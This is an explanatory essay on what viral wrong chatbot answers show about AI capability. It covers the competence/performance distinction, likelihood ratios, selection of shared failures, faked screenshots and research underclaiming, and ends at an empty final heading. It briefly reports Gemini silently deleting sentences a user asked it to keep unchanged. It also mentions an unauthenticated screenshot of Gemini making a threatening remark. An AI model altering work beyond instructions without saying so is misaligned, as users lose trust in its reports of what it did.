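# What bad chatbot answers show about AI capability, now and in the future

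## What does a bad chatbot answer get used to prove?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes give plainly wrong answers, and people have been collecting the worst of them since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Many post them only because they are funny. Others offer them as evidence that artificial intelligence (AI) is overrated, or that machines able to match people at most intellectual work are a long way off. Critics of this reasoning reply that a foolish answer is almost no evidence about what AI systems can do now or will do later. Bored Panda's *57 Times AI Was Confidently Wrong In The Funniest Way Possible* (2026) describes the Reddit forum r/stupidAI, whose members share embarrassing screenshots and, because of them, do not expect AI to take over the world any time soon.

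In a typical case from 2025, a user on a computing forum described asking the paid version of ChatGPT to revise an email they had written, which included dates for that week and the next. The revised email paired the dates with the wrong days of the week and put them in 2024. The user concluded that if ChatGPT could not manage that, superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically everything) was "still a long, long way off".

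In *Relax, humans! Here's why I find ChatGPT reassuringly stupid*, a column for The Independent, Jonathan Margolis uses chatbots' estimates of the number of blades of grass on a football pitch to argue that these systems "know nothing". He says predictions of human extinction won't convince him until AI gives consistent answers about grass. ChatGPT first told him 140 billion, which would put about 1,300 blades on every square centimetre of even a large pitch. Perplexity answered about 250 million, Grok 1.3 billion, Google between 900 million and just over 2 billion, DeepSeek 2 billion and Claude 3 to 5 billion. When he asked ChatGPT again, its answer dropped to between 150 million and a little over 500 million. Margolis's own estimate, however, was 1.4 to 2.1 billion, based on a turf supplier's figure of up to 200,000 blades per square metre and pitch sizes of 7,140 to 10,800 square metres.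 Three of the chatbots had given answers in or near that range, and since the supplier's figure is a maximum, the lower answers are not clearly wrong either.

### What produces the answer

All of these chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text how to continue a text. Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) uses the example of an unfinished sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he... The model computes a probability of coming next for every word in its vocabulary. "Deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities and "grapes" a very low one. During training, a separate program keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. Companies then train the model further to hold a conversation and follow instructions, partly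 on human workers' choices between competing answers.

The finished chatbot usually picks each next piece of text partly at random, guided by those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it lets one model give different answers to the same question. Sampling probably helps explain why ChatGPT gave Margolis two figures up to 900 times apart, though different settings or the earlier conversation may also have contributed. A reasoning model is an LLM with extra training in working through a problem at length before it answers.

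It also helps to distinguish capability from reliability. Capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, even if it doesn't do it every time. Reliability is how often it succeeds in ordinary use. Alex Berenson gives an example in *This is DEFINITELY worth $2 trillion* (2026). His daughter gave Claude a ninth-grade geometry problem with two unknowns. Claude correctly found that x = 20, which makes two of the angles 75 degrees. The third angle was also 75 degrees, so y should have been 15, but Claude mistook it for the neighbouring angle of 105 degrees and answered 21. Claude kept that answer through several objections and changed it only after she pointed out exactly where the angle was. Claude was well able to do the algebra but read the diagram unreliably. Berenson claims only that the consumer versions fall well short of 100 percent reliability, and nothing in the episode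 shows that the most advanced models cannot do very hard mathematics.

Researchers measure such things more systematically with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One well-known benchmark, GSM8K, contains more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems.

### Four claims

Somebody who posts a wrong answer may be claiming any of the following:

1. This product made an error.
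2. This model lacks an ability.
3. This kind of system can never have that ability.
4. Human-level AI is distant or impossible.

For anyone who starts from the wrong answer, each claim on the list takes more evidence to establish than the one above it.

A genuine record of an error is enough to show that a product made it. In May 2026 users shared screenshots in which Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, counted one "f" in "Google" and one "o" in "Gmail". Google acknowledged the problem and said it was working on a fix, as Divya (2026) reported in *Google's AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?*. The finding is modest but useful, because it gives anyone who relies on those summaries for quick facts a reason to check them.

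People often use the same sort of evidence to support much broader claims. In April 2026 a man who posts as Husk published a recording of a voice chat in which ChatGPT insisted that "December" contains an X. The Poke's *This video of ChatGPT insisting that 'December' is spelt with X* (2026) called it a warning against placing too much trust in AI. Five months later the humour site featured another Husk video in *This hilarious video of ChatGPT's struggle to spell 'Seventeen'* (2026), and the headline went on to suggest that "the AI apocalypse might take a while". That headline is a joke, but the forum user with the muddled dates was serious when making the same jump from a bad answer to a forecast about AI.

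Before anyone can conclude that a model lacks an ability, they have to know which model produced the answer. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out on 10 April 2026 that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people assumed. When asked, it gave April 2024 as the date its knowledge ended. Husk's "December" video appeared two days after Willison's note, so it probably showed a model about two years behind the best. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has similarly complained about people who judge AI by its free versions. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his view that the voice mode gets the silliest questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, while the same company's paid coding system spends an hour restructuring an entire code base.

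Even with the right model, one failure doesn't necessarily mean that an ability is missing. *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, compares a chatbot's bad answer to a person coasting through a meeting, who then does better after deciding to concentrate. The post suggests that a chatbot might also improve if the user told it to focus on the question, but doesn't claim to know. Users can test whether the ability is there by asking several times, rewording the question or switching to a reasoning model, but a single screenshot doesn't include any of those checks.

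People can also mistake a chatbot's refusal for inability. SlashGear's *4 Simple Questions ChatGPT Still Can't Answer* (2026) opens its list with subjects that OpenAI's rules prohibit, such as how to make weapons. In The American Conservative's *The Secret's Out* (2026), Ann Coulter cites her failed attempts to get a column punctuated as evidence that AI has "a long way to go" before it can exterminate humanity. In one attempt, Google's Gemini returned a notice that it did not process text with discriminatory claims about particular groups. The request went through once Coulter replaced the sensitive terms with innocuous ones, so Gemini was able to do the task. She also describes a real reliability failure, in which Gemini deleted whole sentences without notice although she had asked it to leave the wording alone.

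SlashGear has a stronger case with riddles. In a study it cites, researchers changed the old puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river by giving the boat three secure compartments, which makes the puzzle trivial. ChatGPT ignored the compartments. If it fails in the same way on many altered riddles, over many attempts, it is reasonable to say that this model lacks an ability. The word "still" in the title deserves some caution, though, because SlashGear also notes that wrong word counts and invented sources were common a year earlier and no longer seemed to be.

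A claim that a kind of system can *never* do something needs a reason that applies to models nobody has built yet. The blogger Twilight Patriot at least offers one in *Can Machines Think Redux*. He asked various chatbots to list the Super Bowls in which the winning score was a prime number. Every one failed, although each could separately list all the Super Bowl scores and all the primes up to 1,000. He thought this was because sports scores and prime numbers hardly ever occur together in the training text, and a system limited to matching patterns cannot think about both at once. But some of the wrong entries came with a note such as "not a prime, but still fun to list", so the chatbot had classified those scores correctly after putting them on the list. That looks more like a bad procedure, in which the check comes after the answer, than an inability to combine two subjects, and a reasoning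 model might well not have the same problem.

The best-known claim of a permanent limit is based on how the systems learn. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, however long it is trained. Mitchell, who quotes them, gives the reasoning behind such views, which is that people learn by exploring and intervening in a physical world, with bodies and a stake in the outcome, while an LLM passively predicts text. Silly errors illustrate this argument, but if it is sound, it would apply just as much to a chatbot that never made them. It is also narrower than it sounds, because chatbots now get much training beyond predicting text, and Mitchell says that they are no longer simply language models.

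Even if LeCun and Browning are right, the date of human-level AI would still be open, since LLMs are not the only kind of AI and researchers can change the design. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Margolis had in mind, argues that superintelligence would kill everybody. Its authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote in July 2025 that ChatGPT felt "generally dumber in some deep sense than a human". In that piece, *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a supplement on the book's website, they allow that ChatGPT's underlying design may be too shallow for general intelligence. If so, they say, the remedy might take one clever invention or four more breakthroughs, and nobody knows which. In *The Shallowness of Current AIs* (2025), they list silly failures, including a Claude model that got stuck in loops while playing a simple Pokémon game, alongside AI's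 gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

So Margolis and the people he doubts agree about much of what they see. *The Problem*, another statement of the case for extreme danger, says we should expect weak AIs to have an odd mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills. Since that forecast already includes silly errors, finding one is very weak evidence against it. A sceptic may fairly answer that the errors don't support the forecast either, and that its supporters need other evidence.

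### The critics and the defenders

Those who object to the practice mostly grant that the errors are real, but they say the errors don't show what this kind of system can ever do or when human-level AI will arrive. Scott Alexander made the point as satire in *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?* (2025), a dialogue in which Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, tries to persuade God that human beings do not really understand anything. Iblis cites a man who fell for the trick question about two things that both weigh a pound, and a woman with a doctorate who drew a poor map of Europe from memory. He concludes that enlarging chimpanzee brains has hit a wall. Since that conclusion is absurd, something must be wrong with the method of questioning a mind until it makes a mistake and then generalising from the mistake.

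The satire works only if human and machine errors are alike, and defenders of the practice deny that they are. *A Bear Case*, an essay that predicts slow progress, argues that an LLM can be extremely good at one task and fail at a very similar one, even when any person who could do the first could also do the second. Mitchell's central observation is also that chatbots answer a question perfectly in one wording and fail on an equivalent one, and she stresses that such failures have persisted as the systems have improved. The defenders' best evidence is therefore a pattern of related failures, like those the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has listed over the years, and they conclude that the systems lack the understanding that would make a person's good answers consistent. Mitchell can also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued in late 2025 that these models generalise dramatically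 worse than people do and that the problem is fundamental.

This is a serious argument against the satire. When a self-described accountant cannot add, people rightly distrust the rest of his work, because humans who have the hard skill also have the easy one. If LLMs can have the hard skill without the easy one, as the defenders say, then a chatbot's failure to spell "seventeen" is poor evidence about its mathematics, and poorer still about its successors. The pattern does support a claim about how present systems generalise, but it doesn't settle whether that weakness will last.

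People can set the screenshots aside without believing that human-level AI is close. Karpathy, who thinks the screenshots mislead people, told an interviewer in 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with the breadth of human ability, was about ten years away. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the view of Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected AI to surpass any human in any specialty by 2030. In the forum thread about the muddled dates, one person agreed with the original poster's conclusion, but on the grounds that none of the machine learning researchers they worked with could see anything like a road map to AGI. This second-hand report of colleagues' opinions is weak evidence, but it does concern the future of AI.

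The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) makes a fuller case of this type. It begins with OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, and it doesn't use silly errors as evidence. It argues that AI advances fastest where feedback is quick and right answers are clear, as in coding and mathematics, and that elsewhere a lack of intelligence is seldom the obstacle. Los Alamos, with its famous physicists, accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. To double the density of their chips, chipmakers today need over 18 times the research staff that they needed in the early 1970s. How well these analogies fit AI is open to dispute, but they bear directly on how quickly intelligence turns into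 results.

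## What can a single wrong answer show?

One wrong answer refutes the claim that a chatbot never gets such questions wrong, but the chatbot may still be able to answer them. Similarly, a basketball player who misses a free throw may still be able to shoot.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern turned this into a maxim on 17 July 2020: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He was addressing users of GPT-3, an OpenAI model released more than two years before ChatGPT that only continued the text it was given. To get an answer, a user had to write text that the answer would naturally complete, such as "The translation of 'cat' in French is", an example from the computer scientist Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023). Users could also change how random the sampling was. Gwern reported that nearly every time GPT-3 "failed" him, he eventually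 found a prompt and settings that worked, so he blamed himself for the failure. Five days later he compared using a half-working prompt to training a very clever cat, which does a trick perfectly once and then doesn't do it the next time.

Chatbots have become easier to use since then, because companies train them to follow instructions. But in 2023 Bowman, who worked at New York University and at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, noted that a model would often fail at a task and then succeed when the request was slightly reworded. Adding "think step by step" could enable a model to solve whole categories of maths and reasoning problems that it had otherwise failed.

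### Competence and performance

Psychologists face the same difficulty with babies and animals, and they deal with it using a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics in the 1960s. Competence is what someone knows, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" despite knowing the right form. But if the same person can't understand a sentence in Mandarin, it's because they lack the knowledge.

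This distinction has changed what psychologists believe about infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. So researchers showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. They seem to know that things fall even though they drop their toys, so dropping toys is a bad test of that knowledge.

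In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to LLMs. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions let them avoid deciding whether an LLM literally knows anything. They complain that researchers readily doubt an LLM's successes but seldom doubt its failures, and they describe several ways an ability can stay hidden.

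One reason a model can give a wrong answer despite having the skill being tested is that the test also demands another skill. Researchers can check an LLM's grammar from its next-word probabilities, by seeing whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They can also ask the model which word is more likely, but then it has to report on language as well as use it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these methods in four experiments on six models, three of them from OpenAI. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave scores at least as good as asking did. The two methods also agreed less as the questions became less like simple word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a bad answer to a question about grammar isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the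 grammar.

A model may also do worse than people because the test conditions were unequal. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study by Lakretz and colleagues, which found that people were better than language models at verb agreement in deeply nested sentences. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

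Sometimes a model has too little computation to finish a problem. LLMs of the usual design cannot solve many problems that need a series of steps if they have to answer at once, but writing out the steps gives them more computation. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces any text. One test sentence described someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, who had to buy larger jars because the *blank* were too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than the correct answer, "glow sticks", but after more rounds it ranked "glow sticks" higher.

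Different mechanisms inside a model can also interfere with each other. Nanda and colleagues studied networks trained on modular addition, which works like a clock face, so that 9 plus 5 is 2. They found that a network could contain a general method for adding and still do badly on new problems, because answers it had memorised in training interfered. Its results improved when further training removed the memorised answers.

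### Katzir's objection

The linguist Roni Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, denies that the distinction between competence and performance applies to LLMs. On his view, their behaviour directly reflects their competence, so every failure is a failure of competence. People who misread a difficult sentence can often get it right if they have more time. Katzir gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang", and asked what the mouse and the cat did. The correct answer is that the mouse sang and the cat taught the mouse, but the chatbot called the sentence nonsensical. When he told it to think a bit longer, it apologised and repeated its verdict. He concluded that extra time and resources did not help it.

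He has a point about how the systems work. As Hu and Levy interpret him, the model and the preceding text together determine the probabilities of the next word, and the model computes those probabilities every time. An LLM doesn't get tired or distracted, so if it gives the right answer a probability of only 10 percent, that reflects how this model responds to this text.

His experiment only weakly supports the general claim, though. GPT-3.5 was not a reasoning model, and its second reply was another short verdict with no working, so asking it to think more probably didn't make it do so. More computation often does help. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which a model scored higher on difficult maths and science tests when it could write more before answering. Katzir also acknowledged that GPT-4 generally seemed to handle nested sentences correctly, which is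 why he used the older model. The networks that learned modular addition are a more direct counterexample, because each one contained a good general method while it was still giving bad answers.

Hu and Levy suggest treating the information in an LLM's probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. Researchers can then measure the two separately, but only if they have access to the probabilities. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide that access.

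Katzir mainly wanted to show that LLMs are bad models of the human mind. He was replying to Steven Piantadosi, who had claimed that LLMs refute Chomsky's approach to language. He had better evidence for this than a chat transcript, because he and two colleagues had tested four LLMs on a rule of English grammar and all four had failed. An LLM could fail as a theory of how people use language and still be able to do the task it got wrong.

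### When "it was only performance" explains too much

If a defender of the model can say "it was only performance" after every failure, no failure can refute the claim of ability. To avoid this, the defender has to name the obstacle and predict what will happen without it. The infant researchers did that, because their explanation implied that babies would do better on a test that didn't involve their hands.

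The defender also has to accept the result if the prediction fails. Firestone gives the example of chimpanzees, which don't learn to speak English even when they grow up around people. The obstacle might have been the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among humans and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

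Firestone draws a similar conclusion about some image-recognition networks. Kim and colleagues trained nine of them to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Even ducklings can do similar tasks. The pictures were simple and there were only two possible answers, so the test itself probably doesn't explain the failures. These results are far better evidence of a missing ability than any single mistake, although they concern networks of that design and not AI in general.

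In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) treat the step from failure to inability as an inference to the best explanation. They argue that an isolated failure is rarely enough to show that a model lacks an ability, but anyone who still credits the model with the ability needs a better explanation of the failure. One of their examples is letter counting, where the model receives words in chunks and has no direct access to the letters. They also point out that people make systematic errors, such as answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that it should be Noah. Early or smaller LLMs often gave the same answer. In either case, a sensible next step is to ask who built the Ark, which tests the knowledge without the trick.

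People who laugh at a machine's errors may forget how often humans make them. Cameron Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the bias of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence.

It isn't always clear what counts as an obstacle. Webb and colleagues found that LLMs matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet and took the models' worse performance as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which LLMs do badly without a programming tool. This defence is respectable because it implies that a suitable tool should close the gap. A sceptic may still object that keeping track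 of positions is part of making the analogy. Millière and Rathkopf would settle such disputes by asking whether the fault lies in the parts of the system that produce its successes, and they think looking inside the model is the most direct way to find out.

A tester can also help too much. If the model succeeds only when the prompt spells out the solution, its success mostly shows that it can follow the tester's solution.

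### What one right answer shows

Bowman also warns against reading too much into a single success. His example is a unicorn that GPT-4 drew by writing instructions in a graphics language. One such result isn't strong evidence that a model can do the task in general, especially if somebody picked it for a demonstration. The model may have memorised that example, or a strategy for such examples, from its training data.

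Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives two related reasons why benchmark scores can overstate ability. The test questions may have been in the training data, which is called contamination. Or the model may answer a new question using similar text from its training data, which Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval.

So Gwern's maxim overstates what a success shows. A success can also be a lucky guess, and his habit of trying prompts until one works makes that more likely. Someone who guesses at random ten times on a question with four options has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a long, working computer program. A success is good evidence of an ability if the question is new, the answer is hard to guess and the tester reports how many tries it took.

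With those conditions, the maxim is right that we learn more from successes than from failures. Bowman also thinks that positive results on well-designed tests are much more reliable than negative ones, but he doesn't dismiss the negative results. In 2023, researchers who had tried in good faith to get correct answers were still finding what looked like systematic weaknesses, even in handling something as basic as negation.

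### How much evidence is one failure?

The other half of the maxim, that sampling can't prove absence, is true if "prove" means to establish with certainty. But a failure can still make it more likely that a model is bad at something, and we can calculate how much more likely with simple probability.

Suppose an optimist thinks a model answers a certain question correctly 90 percent of the time, and a pessimist thinks it does so 10 percent of the time. They ask it once and the answer is wrong. The chance of a wrong answer is 10 percent if the optimist is right and 90 percent if the pessimist is right. The wrong answer is therefore nine times as probable under the pessimist's hypothesis, which is a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 in the pessimist's favour.

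The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. An onlooker who had thought both views equally likely should now be 90 percent confident in the pessimist's. One who had already seen a lot of good evidence for the optimist's view, and favoured it by 99 to 1, should still favour it by 11 to 1. So a single failure can be substantial evidence about how often a model gets a question right, and critics go too far if they call it worthless. But it is evidence about that question, put to that model in that setting.

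More tries help a great deal, because each answer shifts the odds by a factor of nine, towards the optimist if it is right and towards the pessimist if it is wrong. The last column below shows which success rates remain plausible, using a 95 percent confidence interval.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Plausible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 right out of 1 | 9 to 1 for the pessimist | 0 to 97.5% |
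| 1 right out of 10 | 43 million to 1 for the pessimist | 0.3 to 45% |
| 5 right out of 10 | even | 19 to 81% |
| 9 right out of 10 | 43 million to 1 for the optimist | 55 to 99.7% |

After one failure, almost any success rate is still possible. Ten tries narrow the range but leave the exact rate quite uncertain. The huge ratios only compare a success rate of 90 percent with one of 10 percent, and both could be wrong. If the model gets five out of ten right, both probably are wrong, since each would produce that result only about 0.15 percent of the time. A rate of 50 percent would produce it about a quarter of the time.

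It is much harder to show that a model can *never* answer the question. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time fails on 90 percent of tries, so one failure favours "never" over "10 percent" by only 1.1 to 1. Ten failures without a success raise this to 2.9 to 1, and it takes 29 to get past 20 to 1. A single correct answer refutes "never", and if it wasn't guessed or memorised, it is also evidence of the ability. This asymmetry between failures and successes is the sound part of Gwern's maxim.

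The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which usually means starting a new conversation each time. When Berenson's daughter kept objecting to Claude's answer of 21 and Claude kept repeating it, the repetitions added little evidence, because each reply came after the earlier ones in the same chat. Ten tries at one question also measure only that question, so testing a broader ability takes many different problems. A model might get nine geometry problems right every time and a tenth wrong every time, and someone who kept repeating the tenth would conclude that it couldn't do geometry. The 9 to 1 ratio assumes that nobody picked the attempt because of how it turned out, which is rarely true of a screenshot that somebody posted because the answer was funny.

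## How are shared failures selected, and why do they persuade?

People rarely post a chatbot's correct answers to simple questions, because nobody would find them interesting. This makes a shared failure much weaker evidence than a failure in a random check.

Suppose an optimist thinks a chatbot gets 0.1 percent of everyday questions wrong, and a pessimist thinks it gets 1 percent wrong. If they pick one question at random and the chatbot gets it wrong, that result favours the pessimist's estimate by 10 to 1. Now suppose users ask 10,000 questions and post one wrong answer. They would have about 10 to choose from if the optimist is right, and about 100 if the pessimist is right. They were almost certain to have at least one in either case, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 and the post doesn't help to decide between the two rates.

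If a chatbot has error rate p and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n questions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. As n grows, finding at least one failure becomes weaker evidence that the error rate is high.

| Questions asked | Chance of a failure at 0.1% | Chance of a failure at 1% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 to 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.7 to 1 |
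| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | about 1 to 1 |

A posted failure is still evidence against an extremely low error rate. If the chatbot got only one question in ten million wrong, there would be only a 0.1 percent chance of a failure in 10,000 questions. The number of posts could also help in estimating the error rate, because the pessimist expects ten times as many failures. But outsiders would need to know how many questions people asked and what share of the failures they posted, and they seldom know either.

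Popular services answer far more than 10,000 questions. In April 2026 The New York Times published a test by the start-up Oumi, which found errors in about one in ten of Google's AI Overviews. TechSpot reported that, at roughly 5 trillion searches a year, this could mean more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. That figure assumes every search produces an overview, so it is too high if many do not, and *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) warns that such totals are hard to pin down. But even if only one search in ten produced an overview, and only one overview in a thousand was wrong, people would still have about 57,000 wrong answers an hour to post.

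Users also choose the questions. Soon after Google launched AI Overviews across the United States in May 2024, people shared an overview recommending that they eat rocks. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote in the company's blog post *AI Overviews* that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. The overview linked to one of the few web pages on the subject, a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google had also noticed nonsensical new searches that seemed intended to produce errors. The users had found a real weakness, since the system mistook satire for advice, but the answer to a question that almost nobody asks is poor evidence of the answers most people get.

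Anyone who sees such a post can partly correct for the selection by asking the same question again. NBC News' *Glue on pizza?* easily reproduced several of the viral errors and found others. The errors were therefore unlikely to all be rare accidents of sampling, but these checks didn't measure how often ordinary searches went wrong.

### Fakes and missing context

Some of the most popular failures never happened. Google complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots" and denied that the overviews people had shared about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression ever appeared. One screenshot, in which doctors supposedly recommended two or three cigarettes a day during pregnancy, got 9.9 million views, according to Futurism's *Google Accuses Users of Exaggerating Problems With Its Disastrous AI Search Tool*. Futurism called that screenshot a likely fake, but its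 article opened by listing advice to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a genuine error. The bridge screenshot was probably fake too, since it showed a reply to somebody who felt depressed, and Google said the depression overview never appeared.

Google had an obvious interest in calling embarrassing screenshots fake, but Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* also reported that many of the most viral ones were. The article confirmed that AI Overviews did suggest eating one to three rocks a day, and it argued that the fakes were beside the point because the real answers were so bad that almost any fake seemed plausible. That is a fair criticism of Google's product, but plausible fakes also make it harder to work out what the system can do, because they are hard to tell apart from its real errors.

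People also fake screenshots that make chatbots look more capable than they are. In 2026 users claimed that McDonald's customer service bot would debug computer code for free. A source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the images were believed to be fake (*No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*). A similar post about Chipotle's bot had appeared that March, and a company spokeswoman said that somebody had Photoshopped it and that the bot couldn't write code.

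Even a genuine screenshot may leave out what the user typed earlier. In screenshots with 14.7 million views, a user on X kept asking Google's Gemini why KFC is called KFC. Its replies got shorter and more dramatic, and after he mentioned ChatGPT it made a remark about finding him. Nobody has authenticated the conversation. For *Google Gemini's KFC conversation takes an awkward turn*, Business Today journalists asked Gemini whether it could produce such a threat, and its reply described the screenshots as a staged meme. Business Today rightly didn't accept this as proof, and noted that people can edit screenshots or use prompts and settings to influence the replies. A user might, for example, have told the chatbot to act like an irritable friend. A link to the whole conversation would be better evidence than a picture of its last few lines, though it might still not reveal the settings.

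Google advised people to check suspicious screenshots by running the search themselves. This works best straight away, because Google made more than a dozen technical changes within about two weeks of the launch, and a sensible answer after a change doesn't show that the original was fake. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison wrote that he had heard LLM companies talk about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. If companies think of them this way, they have a reason to fix the famous examples first. Google, however, claimed that it works on updates for broad sets of searches rather than simply fixing them one by one.

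Many posts also don't name the model. Suppose people put the same question to a free model and a paid model equally often, and the free one gets it wrong half the time while the paid one gets it wrong 1 percent of the time. About 98 of every 100 wrong answers will then come from the free model. So viewers who assume that an unlabelled failure shows the best available system will usually be mistaken. Even experienced critics don't always test the strongest model, as when Gary Marcus used a free one in 2025.

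### Underclaiming in research

Researchers can mislead each other in much the same way when they cite failures. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) described how researchers in his field, natural language processing, made the best systems seem significantly less capable than they were.

Bowman's main example concerns SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages of text. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple algorithm could add text to the passages that fooled many of the best systems but not people. The strongest system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions, but only 39 and 50 on two altered sets. By 2019 a newer system, XLNet, scored 69 and 77 on those sets, roughly halving the errors. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and other widely cited papers did the same.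 Bowman argued that the 2017 result couldn't show that the latest systems still had the problem, though he knew of no results for those systems on the altered sets and so couldn't show that they had overcome it.

Bowman also found that studies of what models get wrong come out long after the models do. He took a random sample of ten such papers from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, which came out in 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years, although a similar check of a conference later in 2021 found a gap of two years. Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time and that researchers have a reason to use older models when reproducing earlier findings. But anyone who reviews the literature will compare the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of old ones, and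 may wrongly conclude that the successes aren't credible. On a test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have studied with nearly the same software, got 96 percent.

Some papers treat a philosophical argument as a claim about performance. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Bowman finds this convincing if "meaning" is the relation between language and something outside it. But on that definition a system could translate perfectly without access to meaning, so the argument gives no reason to expect bad translations. Other researchers cited it as if it explained the errors of particular models. One paper used it to motivate a new training technique, although a model trained that way would still learn from form alone.

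Bowman's third complaint is about adversarially collected tests, in which people look for questions that a particular model gets wrong and keep only those, so that model scores zero. Suppose one model gets 99 percent of ordinary questions right and another gets 50 percent right, and researchers build a test for each from 1,000 questions it got wrong. Both models will score zero on their own test, despite the difference in ability. Another model could do well on the first model's test without being any better, because it makes different mistakes. A model that works very similarly to the first would do badly on that test, however capable it was.

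The same method could make people look incompetent. Annotators often disagree about the right answer because the question calls for judgment, so even a careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority. That person would score zero on a test made up only of the questions where they disagreed. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are meaningless as measures of ability. He treats whether such tests can fairly compare models as a separate question, and he agrees that they can help researchers find the limits of their models and training data. A collection of funny screenshots is an informal test of this type, except that it usually mixes the failures of many models.

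Bowman accepts that researchers also exaggerate what systems can do, and that this is harmful. The adversarial SQuAD results were useful because they corrected inflated expectations, and he criticises a prominent 2018 paper for severely overstating its case in claiming that machine translation had reached human level. But he thinks that researchers who play down what systems can do, perhaps hoping to discourage harmful uses, will probably lose influence. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say the system doesn't understand language, and it may then ignore their correct warnings that the system is biased. He also worries that people who underestimate present systems will be badly prepared for later ones.

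He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers are likely to reproduce an old model's successes in the next one but not its failures. He also wants reviewers to check negative claims as strictly as positive ones. He calls for better benchmarks, software for easily repeating old analyses on new models, and better forecasts of what future models will do.

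Bowman selected his examples of papers with misleading citations, mostly from prominent work. They show that respected researchers made these mistakes, but not how common the mistakes were. His figures for the delay are better evidence of a general pattern because he sampled those papers at random, though ten is a small sample. In any case, his rule is easy to follow, since someone posting a screenshot could satisfy it in one sentence.

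### Why easy mistakes persuade

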